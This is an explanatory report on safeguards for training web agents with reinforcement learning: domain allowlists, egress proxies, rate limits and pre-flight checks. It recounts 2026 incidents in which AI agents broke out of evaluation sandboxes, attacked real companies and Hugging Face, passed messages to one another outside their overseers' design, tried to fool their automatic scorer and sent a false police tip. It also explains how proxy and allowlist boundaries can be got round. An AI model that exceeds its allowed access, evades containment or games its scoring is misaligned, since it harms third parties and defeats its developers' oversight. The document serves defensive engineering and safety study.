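# Operational safeguards for training web agents: domain allowlists, test-only credentials, rate limits and circuit breakers

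## How web agents are trained and where the safeguards sit

A web agent is an AI model that acts on websites by opening pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. Developers train these models largely through practice. They start many copies of a model, each in its own browser, have each copy attempt a task, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This is called reinforcement learning (RL). Some developers run it on replicas of websites that they host themselves. Others use the live web, where the pages belong to shops, public agencies and private people who may not know their sites are being used for training.

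Operational safeguards are the measures a developer uses to keep a training run from harming anyone. They consist of a list of domains the agent may visit, accounts and passwords that can do no damage, limits on traffic, automatic stops, and a record of everything the safeguards blocked. No public standard covers them all. AI developers have documented some of these measures, researchers have tested others, and the rest come from ordinary web engineering.

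### The training loop

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of training a small agent on live websites. A task consists of a starting address and an instruction. At each step the model receives a screenshot of the page, the address, a list of open tabs and a short note on what its last action did. It writes out its reasoning and then calls one or more of 13 browser tools, such as click, write, scroll and go to an address. The attempt ends when the agent declares the task done, runs out of steps, or the browser fails. A complete attempt, recorded and scored, is called a rollout; many papers also call it a trajectory.

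A second AI model, the judge, then reads the instruction, the final answer, the recent screenshots and the history of actions, and rates the attempt a success or a failure. The attempt gets a positive score if it succeeds in the correct format, a negative score if it contains repeated formatting errors, and zero otherwise.

The update compares attempts at the same task with one another. For each attempt the training software computes an advantage:

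advantage = (score of this attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent tries a task four times and succeeds once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. The update makes what the model wrote at every step of the successful attempt more likely, and what it wrote in the failed attempts less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. A typical run called the judge about 43,200 times, on a pool of roughly 2,200 tasks.

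This score covers format and task success but not the attempt's effects on the website, which is a problem for the site's owner. Because credit goes to the whole attempt, training reinforces a needless form submission in a successful rollout as much as the steps that solved the task.

### Training, evaluation and release

Training changes the model, while in evaluation the developer runs a fixed model through tasks to measure what it can do, usually before release and sometimes with safety features switched off. After release, customers set the tasks. Training, evaluation and customer use can share browsers, software and network connections, so a barrier that fails in one may well fail in another.

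Most of the public evidence comes from evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which models got past network isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that four break-ins by its models all happened in cybersecurity evaluations. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL, and found nothing else as severe. This is some reassurance about training, but it is limited because an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident, and the finding doesn't rule out many minor incidents.

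Incidents have also occurred during training. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites "during internal training and evaluation", a phrase that doesn't specify how much occurred in each. In *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Huamani and Burke (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a continuing review of agents' internet use that also covers both training and evaluation. The incidents therefore provide considerable evidence of how barriers fail, but much less of how often they fail in training.

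### Why training is riskier for outsiders than ordinary use

First, the model is unfinished. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that an untrained agent "will click random buttons, delete data, or buy $5,000 items", which is one reason the lab trains on simulated sites. Yang and colleagues used live sites, but first had their model imitate 412 successful demonstrations to make its exploration productive. This probably also reduced random clicking on those sites.

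Training deliberately lets the agent explore and fail. The agent learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Amazon AGI Lab therefore favours tasks that the agent currently completes about 30 to 70 per cent of the time. On live websites, a training run like this would fail at a third to two thirds of its attempts, and the developer would keep replacing the tasks the agent had mastered with harder ones.

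Agents also face pressure to finish their tasks. Anthropic observed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that cybersecurity evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. RL can build this pressure into the model. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could score highly without doing the task as intended, a fault known as reward hacking. In simulations, the model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete the task. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, so this is evidence about badly built training tasks more than about RL in general. But in a spring 2026 review, Anthropic also flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems, including reward hacking.

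Nobody watches each step of a training run, because asking a person to approve every click would bring it to a halt. Even when a user is present, supervision is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93 per cent of permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw.

Training can also generate a lot of traffic. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects 1,800 rollouts, averaging 13.2 steps each, in 30 minutes, or about 13 browser steps a second. Its training set spans 127,645 websites, but the 20 most frequent account for about half of its 292,092 tasks, so traffic from such a set can be very uneven. An amount of traffic that is minor for the developer can overwhelm a small site. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure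 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The effect on the wiki's owner is much the same whether those agents were being trained or tested.

In a hypothetical training run larger than WebGym's, a developer keeps 2,000 browser sessions open in parallel. The agents are allowed to visit 50 domains, all live websites owned by others, and each session performs one page action every 5 seconds.

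- The run as a whole performs 400 page actions a second, or 1.44 million an hour.
- Spread evenly, that is 8 actions a second on each domain. If half the traffic went to five popular sites, each of those five would receive 40 a second.
- With rollouts of WebGym's average length, each lasts about 66 seconds, and the run completes roughly 109,000 an hour if the time for start-up and scoring is ignored.

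At that pace, a mishap that occurs in one attempt in 100,000 would happen about once an hour. A developer who tried the agent a few hundred times beforehand would probably never have seen it.

### The path of one request

In one session from this run, the agent has to find the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M on a shop's website.

1. The model receives the screenshot and the accompanying text, and writes out its next tool calls: click the search box, type "blue cotton shirt", press Enter.
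2. The harness, which is the software around the model, reads those calls and carries them out in the browser. In the system that Yang and colleagues built, one model output can hold several calls, so a count of model outputs would understate what the website receives.
3. The browser turns the key press into network traffic. It requests the page of results and then, usually, images and scripts, some of them from other companies' domains.
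4. Each request reaches the egress proxy, a gateway through which all outgoing traffic must pass. The proxy compares the destination with the list of permitted domains and forwards the request or refuses it. It can also do more than that. For the web version of its coding agent, Anthropic uses a proxy that checks the agent's credential and the content of certain requests, and only then attaches the real access token and sends the request on.
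5. The shop's server answers. The response travels back through the proxy to the browser, the harness takes a new screenshot and adds a note on what changed, and the model begins its next step.

The harness records which button the agent pressed, but only for actions that go through its own tools. The proxy handles all the traffic but has no record of button presses, and unless it decrypts the connection, it can read little beyond the name of the site. A developer who wants to permit searches and forbid purchases on the same shopping site therefore cannot rely on a list of domains alone.

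The table shows where each safeguard sits on this path. A state-changing action is one that alters something on a website, such as submitting a form or buying an item.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Whom or what it chiefly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-flight check: a test that the restrictions are in force | Before the first session opens | Third parties; the developer |
| Domain allowlist: the only domains the agent may reach | Egress proxy | Every website that is not on the list |
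| Limits on state-changing actions | Harness; also the proxy, if it can read the request | Permitted websites and the people who rely on them |
| Test-only credentials, and a vault for real secrets | Login step or proxy, out of the model's reach | Account holders; the developer |
| Rate limit and concurrency cap: ceilings on requests and on open sessions | Proxy, and the scheduler that opens sessions | Permitted websites; the training data |
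| Circuit breaker: an automatic stop when a measured signal crosses a threshold | Monitoring attached to the proxy and harness | Websites under strain; the developer; the training data |
| Blocked-action log: the record of every refusal | Every point that can refuse an action | The developer; the training data |

The allowlist protects only sites outside the 50 domains, so the safeguards below it in the table are needed to protect the 50 themselves. The training data appears in the last column because problems with a website can make the scores unreliable. Yang and colleagues list bot detection, blocking and network failures among the hazards of live sites, and they built their browser system to separate such failures from the model's own mistakes. If the shop starts turning the agent away, a sensible attempt scores zero, and the model learns from an error it didn't make.

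### Enforced limits and instructions

A developer can keep an agent off a website by instructing the model not to go there or by making the proxy refuse the connection. Only the second is an enforced limit, which holds whatever the model writes. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its account of containment, saying that controls on the environment set a hard boundary, while prompts and training "shape only what the agent tends to do".

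Instructions can fail by leaving something out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had forbidden a Claude model to buy anything, log in, open accounts, give out personal data, or send anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms in general, and the model sent an invented tip through a police form. A harness that refused every form submission would have stopped it regardless of the prompt's wording, but would also have blocked many harmless searches, since a search box is often a form too.

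Some safeguards fall between the two. A classifier, a smaller model that inspects each action before it happens, can block an action whatever the agent decides, but it relies on judgement and misses some. Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent catches roughly 83 per cent of overeager actions before they execute. At 1.44 million page actions an hour, missing the other 17 per cent could let many through, even if overeager actions were rare.

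An enforced limit applies only to traffic that passes through it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude got around restrictions in the tool it used to fetch pages. A rule inside one tool is weaker than the same rule at a gateway that all traffic must pass through.

Prompts often also contain claims about the environment, which are neither instructions nor limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's prompts told the models they had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The claim did not block access, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do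 not have internet access", and to verify the isolation separately before each evaluation.

Instructions are still worth writing. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Instructions can also prohibit things that no proxy rule can, such as making up facts in a message to a stranger. But they only make a bad action less likely, and at 109,000 attempts an hour, that is not enough for actions that must never happen even once.

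## Domain allowlists: how they are written, enforced and changed

A domain allowlist names the only internet domains that an agent may reach. It is default-deny, meaning that the egress proxy refuses every destination that matches no entry. With a blocklist, the proxy forwards everything except traffic to the listed domains, so it protects only the sites that somebody thought of in advance. Hardly anyone compiling a blocklist would have thought of the little-used German developers' wiki where OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts. An enforced allowlist would have kept the agents off the wiki unless a person had deliberately added it to the list.

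Full isolation goes further and blocks every outside website. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic recommends a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own interface. With this setup, a developer can train a web agent only on copies of websites that run inside the isolated environment.

A provenance rule limits where an agent may get an address from but allows any domain. Claude's fetch tool, which retrieves the text of a page without operating a browser, follows such a rule. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, it opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or a search result. This stops a manipulated model from composing an address that carries private data to an attacker's server. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, pointed out that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message,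 so the tool can accept an attacker's address too. He called a domain allowlist a much stronger mechanism.

Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reported that Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, city and employer by exploiting the tool's permission to follow links in pages it had fetched. Anthropic then tightened the rule by removing that permission. A browser agent navigates mostly by clicking links, so a rule this strict would keep it from getting past its first page. Developers can combine a provenance rule with an allowlist on a fetch tool, and Anthropic returns a different error code for each kind of refusal.

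### From a host name to a connection

An allowlist works only if the agent cannot reach the network any other way. Anthropic documents one way to ensure this in Claude Code, its coding agent, which can run shell commands in a sandbox. On Linux, each command runs in a separate network space whose only route to the outside is through a proxy. A program that ignores the proxy cannot connect even to a permitted host, and other kinds of traffic, such as UDP, cannot leave. In *Permission Denied*, a test of coding agents under security restrictions, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) likewise placed a fixed allowlist behind a proxy that the agent could not reconfigure. An allowlist can cover less than a developer expects. For example, Claude Code's list for shell commands does not limit its separate fetch tool.

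After a host name such as `www.shop.example` matches an allowlist entry, the proxy looks up its numerical address. That address also needs checking, because whoever controls a domain decides which address its name leads to. Anthropic's proxy refuses a permitted name that leads only to local addresses, such as the machine itself or the internal address where cloud machines fetch their settings. Versions before 2.1.284 connected to any address the lookup returned. The proxy still connects when a permitted name leads to a private company network, so a developer whose training machines share such a network needs an additional rule.

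A firewall can instead apply the list to IP addresses. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes an Anthropic template that does this for development containers. The firewall covers programs that ignore the proxy. But one IP address often serves many unrelated websites, and websites change their addresses, so a list of IP addresses is coarser than a list of domains and goes out of date sooner.

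Browsers encrypt most web traffic, so a proxy that does not decrypt it can observe only the host name and the amount and timing of the traffic. It cannot distinguish a page view from a form submission. It also has to rely on the host name supplied by the software inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that software could exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist, and advises developers who need stronger guarantees to use a proxy that decrypts traffic.

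To decrypt traffic, the proxy accepts the browser's encrypted connection itself, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the website. The browser has to trust the proxy's certificate. The developer can then write rules about individual pages and form submissions, but the proxy also handles passwords and cookies in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target. The developer doesn't have to decrypt every connection. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the proxy in OpenAI's coding agent Codex can allow a connection, refuse it and record the refusal, or decrypt it, depending on the policy.

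### Which hosts an entry covers

The same allowlist entry can cover different hosts in different software. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, which covers Claude's web search and fetch tools; agent-browser's *Security*, which documents a command-line tool for controlling a browser; and Docker's *Fetch Tool*.

| Software | What `shop.example` covers | Other forms |
|---|---|---|
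| Anthropic's web tools | The host and all its subdomains | `www.shop.example` narrows the entry to that subdomain; `*.shop.example` is invalid |
| agent-browser | That exact host | `*.shop.example` covers the host and all its subdomains |
| Docker's fetch tool | The host and all its subdomains | `.shop.example` covers only the subdomains |

A developer who copies a list unchanged from agent-browser to Docker's tool would therefore allow every subdomain of every plain entry. This matters most on hosting platforms that give each customer a subdomain, because one broad entry admits thousands of sites run by strangers. Even an entry for a single host can be too broad. Docker cautions that allowing github.com allows everything on it, including content uploaded by users.

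People reading an allowlist can also mistake a false domain for a familiar one, because a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a". Anthropic advises developers to use ASCII characters where possible and to audit their lists regularly for non-ASCII characters.

Redirects and supporting files also complicate matching. When a website redirects the browser to a different address, the software must check that address as if the agent had requested it directly. A proxy does this whenever the redirect leads to a new host, because the browser has to open a new connection. A fetch tool that follows redirects internally must check every hop itself. It should also avoid passing secrets along. When a redirect leads to another host, Docker's tool removes any request headers the operator supplied.

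Most pages load scripts, fonts and images from other companies' domains. agent-browser blocks these requests unless their hosts are on the allowlist, and according to its documentation, pages will break if the hosts are missing. The developer therefore has to add hosts that appear in none of the tasks. The agent could then visit any of these hosts directly, because a proxy that does not decrypt traffic cannot distinguish opening a page from loading an image.

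### Five requests against a sample list

Suppose the run that sends agents to look for a blue cotton shirt also includes tasks on a museum's website. The developer uses agent-browser's matching rules and a proxy that checks lookups as Anthropic's does. The list has three entries:

- `www.shop.example`, for the shop's pages
- `*.museum.example`, for the museum's pages on all its subdomains
- `cdn.assets.example`, for the shop's style sheets and product images

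| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for shirts on `www.shop.example` | Allow | The host matches exactly. The page's images also load, because their host has its own entry. |
| Open the checkout on `pay.shop.example` | Refuse | The shop's entry covers one host, and this is another. |
| Follow an offer on `www.shop.example` that redirects to `deals.partner.example` | Allow the first request, refuse the second | The redirect leads to a host with no entry. |
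| Open `archive.museum.example`, whose name leads to the proxy's own machine | Refuse | The name matches the wildcard, but the address fails the check after lookup. |
| Post a product review on `www.shop.example` | Allow | The host matches, and an allowlist of domains has no rule about forms. |

The second decision depends on which hostname the shop uses for checkout. If checkout were on `www.shop.example`, the same list would let the agent reach the payment page.

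### Changing the list

A list for a long training run changes often, as task writers bring in new websites and old ones stop working. Version control, the engineering practice of storing every state of a file with a record of who changed it and why, keeps these changes traceable. A full record for one entry might look like this:

- **Entry:** `cdn.assets.example`
- **Reason:** the shop's product pages do not display without it
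- **Owner:** the engineer who maintains the shopping tasks
- **Reviewer:** a security engineer from another team
- **Expires:** 1 March 2027

Entries expire so that they are reviewed again, since a website can change hands or add functions after the first review. To add an entry, an engineer proposes a change to the allowlist file, and a second person approves it before it takes effect. The reviewer considers whether the task needs the site, what any wildcard lets in, and what the site's forms do. A removal can take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, because it only narrows access.

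Automated checks can catch some mistakes before a run starts. For example, agent-browser rejects an empty allowlist with an error. Another program might treat an empty list as permission to visit any domain, so one bad edit would remove the whole restriction.

Published practice covers only parts of this scheme. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they merge, and in spring 2026 it required every repaired RL environment to pass certification again before returning to training. It did not mention domain lists when describing either practice. In Claude Code, administrators can lock the network list so that only centrally managed entries apply. Without that lock, developers can add entries, and a user who answers a prompt with "don't ask again" also allows that host in future sessions. In training, this would let the list grow without review, though it may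 suit interactive use. A separate strict setting makes the proxy refuse unknown hosts without prompting anyone.

No AI developer appears to have published an account of recording a reason, owner and expiry date for each allowed domain in a training run, or of storing the allowlist's version with every rollout. These remain recommendations from ordinary software engineering, but storing the version is especially useful in RL, where attempts at the same task are scored against each other. Suppose the agent makes a group of four attempts at one task, and someone adds a missing host to the list after the second. The first two attempts fail because the page doesn't load, and the other two succeed. The scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update then favours whatever the model wrote in the later attempts, even though they succeeded because the list had changed. If each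 rollout's record includes the list's version, the training software can discard such a group. It is better still for the developer to keep the list fixed until every attempt in a group has finished.

The record should also include the version of the matching software, because an update can change which pages an unchanged list permits. An earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation for its fetch tool listed entries with a path, such as `example.com/blog`, as supported. Under the tool's current rules, such entries never match an address.

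If a bad entry gets through, the developer rolls back to the previous version. The proxy must also close connections it opened under the bad entry, since a new list may not affect a session in progress. The developer can then use the stored version numbers to find the rollouts that need inspection. Rollback prevents further visits, but it can't withdraw a message that an agent has already sent.

### How large lists are made

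Reviewing each site individually is practical for 50 domains but not for WebGym's 127,645 websites, so developers of large task sets have to automate the selection. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) describe one such process, InSTA, in *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*. They took the million highest-ranked hosts from a public map of links between websites, gave each domain name to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it either to write a task for the site or to reject it. They told the model to reject harmful or adult sites, sites that require an account, and addresses not meant for human visitors, and to reject a site whenever it was unsure. The job took 14 hours on 16 graphics processors. The model rejected 85 per cent of the candidates, leaving about 150,000.

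Trabucco and colleagues report that language models detected unsafe sites with 97 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for people, in a test of 100 domains, half of them safe and half unsafe. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge | Unsafe sites caught, of 50 | Safe sites wrongly rejected, of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 2 | 97% |
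| GPT-4o | 50 | 5 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 15 | 85% |
| Human baseline | 42 | 17 | 75% |

The 97 per cent score was Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The model that filtered the million sites scored 85 per cent, but all of its errors were rejections of safe sites, so the lower score matters less for safety. The human baseline is weaker evidence because it comes from one person, who had to judge each site by its name without visiting it. The models were also given only the names, but their training data probably included many more of them than the person knew. The test therefore doesn't show that a model would outperform a careful reviewer who opened the site.

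A check that catches all 50 unsafe sites in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. If half of the million candidates were unsafe, even a 1 per cent miss rate would leave 5,000 unsafe sites in the final list.

The larger gap is that the criteria for "safe" did not cover whether a site could handle the traffic, whether its owner agreed to the visits, or what would happen if an agent submitted a form. They dealt mainly with content that would be bad for an agent to learn from. Trabucco and colleagues' 50 safe examples included the websites of a state health department and several US cities, where a form may well reach an official. The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police went through a public website of this kind.

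Many site owners publish a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, and Anthropic's fetch tool can refuse to fetch pages that the file disallows. Trabucco and colleagues propose a similar file for agents, in which owners could limit agents' visits or exclude them from certain pages. A developer could consult either file when compiling an allowlist. InSTA's 150,000 sites are starting points for tasks. To enforce them as an allowlist, a developer would still have to load them into a proxy and add the supporting hosts that their pages need.

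### The cost of a short list

The main objection to a short allowlist is that it narrows what the agent can learn. An agent that practises on 50 websites may master their menus and search boxes and then struggle elsewhere. Trabucco and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained agents on human demonstrations from two existing collections, which cover at most about 200 popular sites, and tested them on 500 tasks from InSTA's much wider range. When InSTA data made up a fifth of the training mix, the agents chose the right action on the right part of the page about two and a half times as often. The addition made little difference on the collections' own test sets.

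The experiment probably overstates the benefit of training on more websites. The 500 test tasks came from the same process as the added training data, and the researchers kept only tasks that an earlier agent had completed. The agents may also have gained from practising on similar tasks.

One option is to make the list longer, which preserves breadth but means that an automated filter, with the weaknesses described above, checks most entries. Another is to visit many sites once and train on the recordings. Trabucco and colleagues did this, so their training generated no further traffic, but an agent can't try out new behaviour on a recording.

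A third option is to give each rollout its own short allowlist. A run could then cover 100,000 websites while each session reached only the site in its task and the hosts that site needs. Claude Code does something similar for single commands. The model names the hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews them, and the proxy opens them for that command alone. In training, it would be safer to derive the hosts from the task, so that the agent can't influence its own limits. With separate lists, a mistaken entry would expose a website to a handful of rollouts, rather than to all of them as a shared list would.

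Short allowlists for each rollout don't suit tasks that span several websites, such as comparing prices at different shops or following a search result to an unfamiliar page. For these tasks, the developer has to predict the destinations or accept that some attempts will fail at the proxy. Strict limits can also make a task impossible. Davidovich and colleagues found that 7 of their 89 coding tasks had no solution under their strictest policy, which also restricted files and user privileges. A developer who tightens a list should check that every task still has a permitted solution before training starts.

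## Checking that the network boundary is closed

An allowlist records the network boundary a developer intends, but what a program inside the session can actually reach depends as much on the machines, proxies and internal services along the way as on the list. Most of the worst incidents disclosed in 2026 happened where the actual boundary differed from the intended one. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real organisations from test environments that should have had no internet access.

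### An open connection that nobody had noticed

Between January and July 2026, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in seven runs of cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's September assessment. The evaluations were all capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. In these exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts ruled out internet access but set no limits on where the model could search. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither company noticed until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to review its past evaluations.

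| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose domain name matched the fictional target's, took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software; 15 systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
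| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed the intrusion, so developers can't count on victims to report an open boundary.

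OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet in the same way, during Irregular's evaluations. Willison (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that in one test, a model exploited a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access "was unintentionally made available" in a few of its environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts breaches at three AI developers involving Irregular and calls them a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. A developer that hires an outside tester also depends on the tester's network configuration, however well it has sealed its own machines.

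### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the prompts were wrong about internet access and the exercise required the models to attack something. Its other reasons were that the models, in their written reasoning, repeatedly described the systems they found as simulated, and that the newest of the three stopped once it realised its target was real.

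By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned as well. It named two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed, because its only evidence for them was what Claude had written.

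Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the recorded run, changed some of what it had read, and compared its actions. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its resampled runs, so its original decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised during the original runs that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable.

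Anthropic also showed individual results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model. The copies, which didn't see the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This is consistent with biased reasoning. But the copies presumably didn't see the prompt's false claim about the internet either, so the test can't separate the effect of the model's own bias from the effect of being misinformed. Studies of the models' internal activity gave only weak evidence.

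Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The September work found that the harm from an open boundary also depends heavily on the model. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. Even so, 30 per cent is far too high for a developer to rely on the model to stop when the boundary is open.

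Nobody outside Anthropic has yet published a check of this account. Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter review that METR published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, without access to staff or transcripts.

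### A way out through a permitted service

OpenAI's test environment blocked direct connections to the internet. Its agents still needed to install software, so they were allowed to connect to an internal package service, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI's technical report describes how previously unknown flaws in this service became the agents' main way out of the environment.

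The boundary first failed during RL. On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that needed files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it could not complete the task as intended. It tried to get out through the package service and failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May. Agents also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not recognize its significance.

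In early July, the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents regained internet access through a different flaw. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software, and they attacked Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. The early July repairs had fixed specific flaws, but agents could still reach a service that could itself reach the internet. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment.

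Training may also have made the models more inclined to look for a way out. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The scoring rule makes this plausible. When a task has no legitimate solution, an attempt that stays within its limits cannot earn the reward. If one of four attempts passes by breaking out, the update favours that attempt over the three that stayed within the limits.

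OpenAI's report describes a training task that told an agent to set the time on a post through an interface that had no function for doing so. The agent took administrative control of its machine, changed the time and received a positive score. OpenAI says only that such reinforcement may have contributed to the attack, and a rising rate within one run can't establish the cause.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They disagree somewhat with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI describes searching for solutions online as a primary driver, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude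 that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, tasks that the agents could not solve played a large role.

The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of the training runs in May. The researchers also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Checks that refuse to start a run

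A pre-flight check tests the boundary from the inside and keeps a run from starting if any restriction is missing. Besides asking outside evaluators to verify isolation before each evaluation, Anthropic is building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. No AI developer appears to have published a check that automatically blocks a training run, so the design below comes from ordinary engineering practice. For the run that uses the shop and museum websites, it could work as follows:

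1. Compare the allowlist and the proxy software with the versions that the reviewers approved.
2. From inside a browser session, open a page on `www.shop.example`. This must succeed.
3. Request a page from a test server that the developer owns and has left off the list. The proxy must refuse, and the server's own log must show no visit.
4. Try to reach the test server without going through the proxy, using each kind of traffic that the session could send. Every attempt must fail.
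5. List the internal services that the session can reach, and confirm that none of them will contact the test server on its behalf.
6. Start the run only if every result is as expected. A missing result counts as a failure.

The second step is necessary because a session with a dead connection would pass every test that checks whether requests are blocked. If the developer uses its own test server, a failed test disturbs nobody, and the developer can check the server's log for requests that got out even though the session received no answer.

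The check has to run where the agent runs. Suppose the 2,000 browser sessions are spread evenly over 100 machines, and one machine still has an old configuration with no proxy. At 109,000 rollouts an hour, about 1,090 would run on that machine. An engineer who tested five machines at random would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Testing inside every new session would find the machine as soon as a session started there. If the test took one second, it would add about 1.5 per cent to a 66-second rollout.

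A boundary that was closed at the start can open later. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to create a gap. It is building automated tools that regularly test whether its network restrictions still hold. In a long training run, the developer can repeat the pre-flight check on a schedule and close the sessions if the check fails.

The 2026 incidents give some idea of what such a check would catch.

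| Incident | Intended boundary | Actual boundary | Would a request to an outside test server have revealed the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Irregular's evaluations | No internet access | Open | Yes |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | No internet access | Closed to direct requests, but open through flaws in a permitted service | Probably not: OpenAI's controls refused a direct attempt during the incident itself |
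| Claude Mythos 5 in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Internet access allowed | Open, as intended | No, because there was no gap |

The fifth step of the check only partly addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had. It would catch a package service that openly forwards requests to any address, but not one that does so only when someone exploits an unknown flaw. Giving the service no live connection is safer. The developer can download the packages in advance, inspect them and serve them from a machine with no route to the internet.

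The British tests left the internet connection open on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Training agents on live websites carries some of the same risk, because those sites have to stay reachable and a pre-flight check can confirm only that the rest of the internet is closed.

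### Testing the sandbox and the tasks

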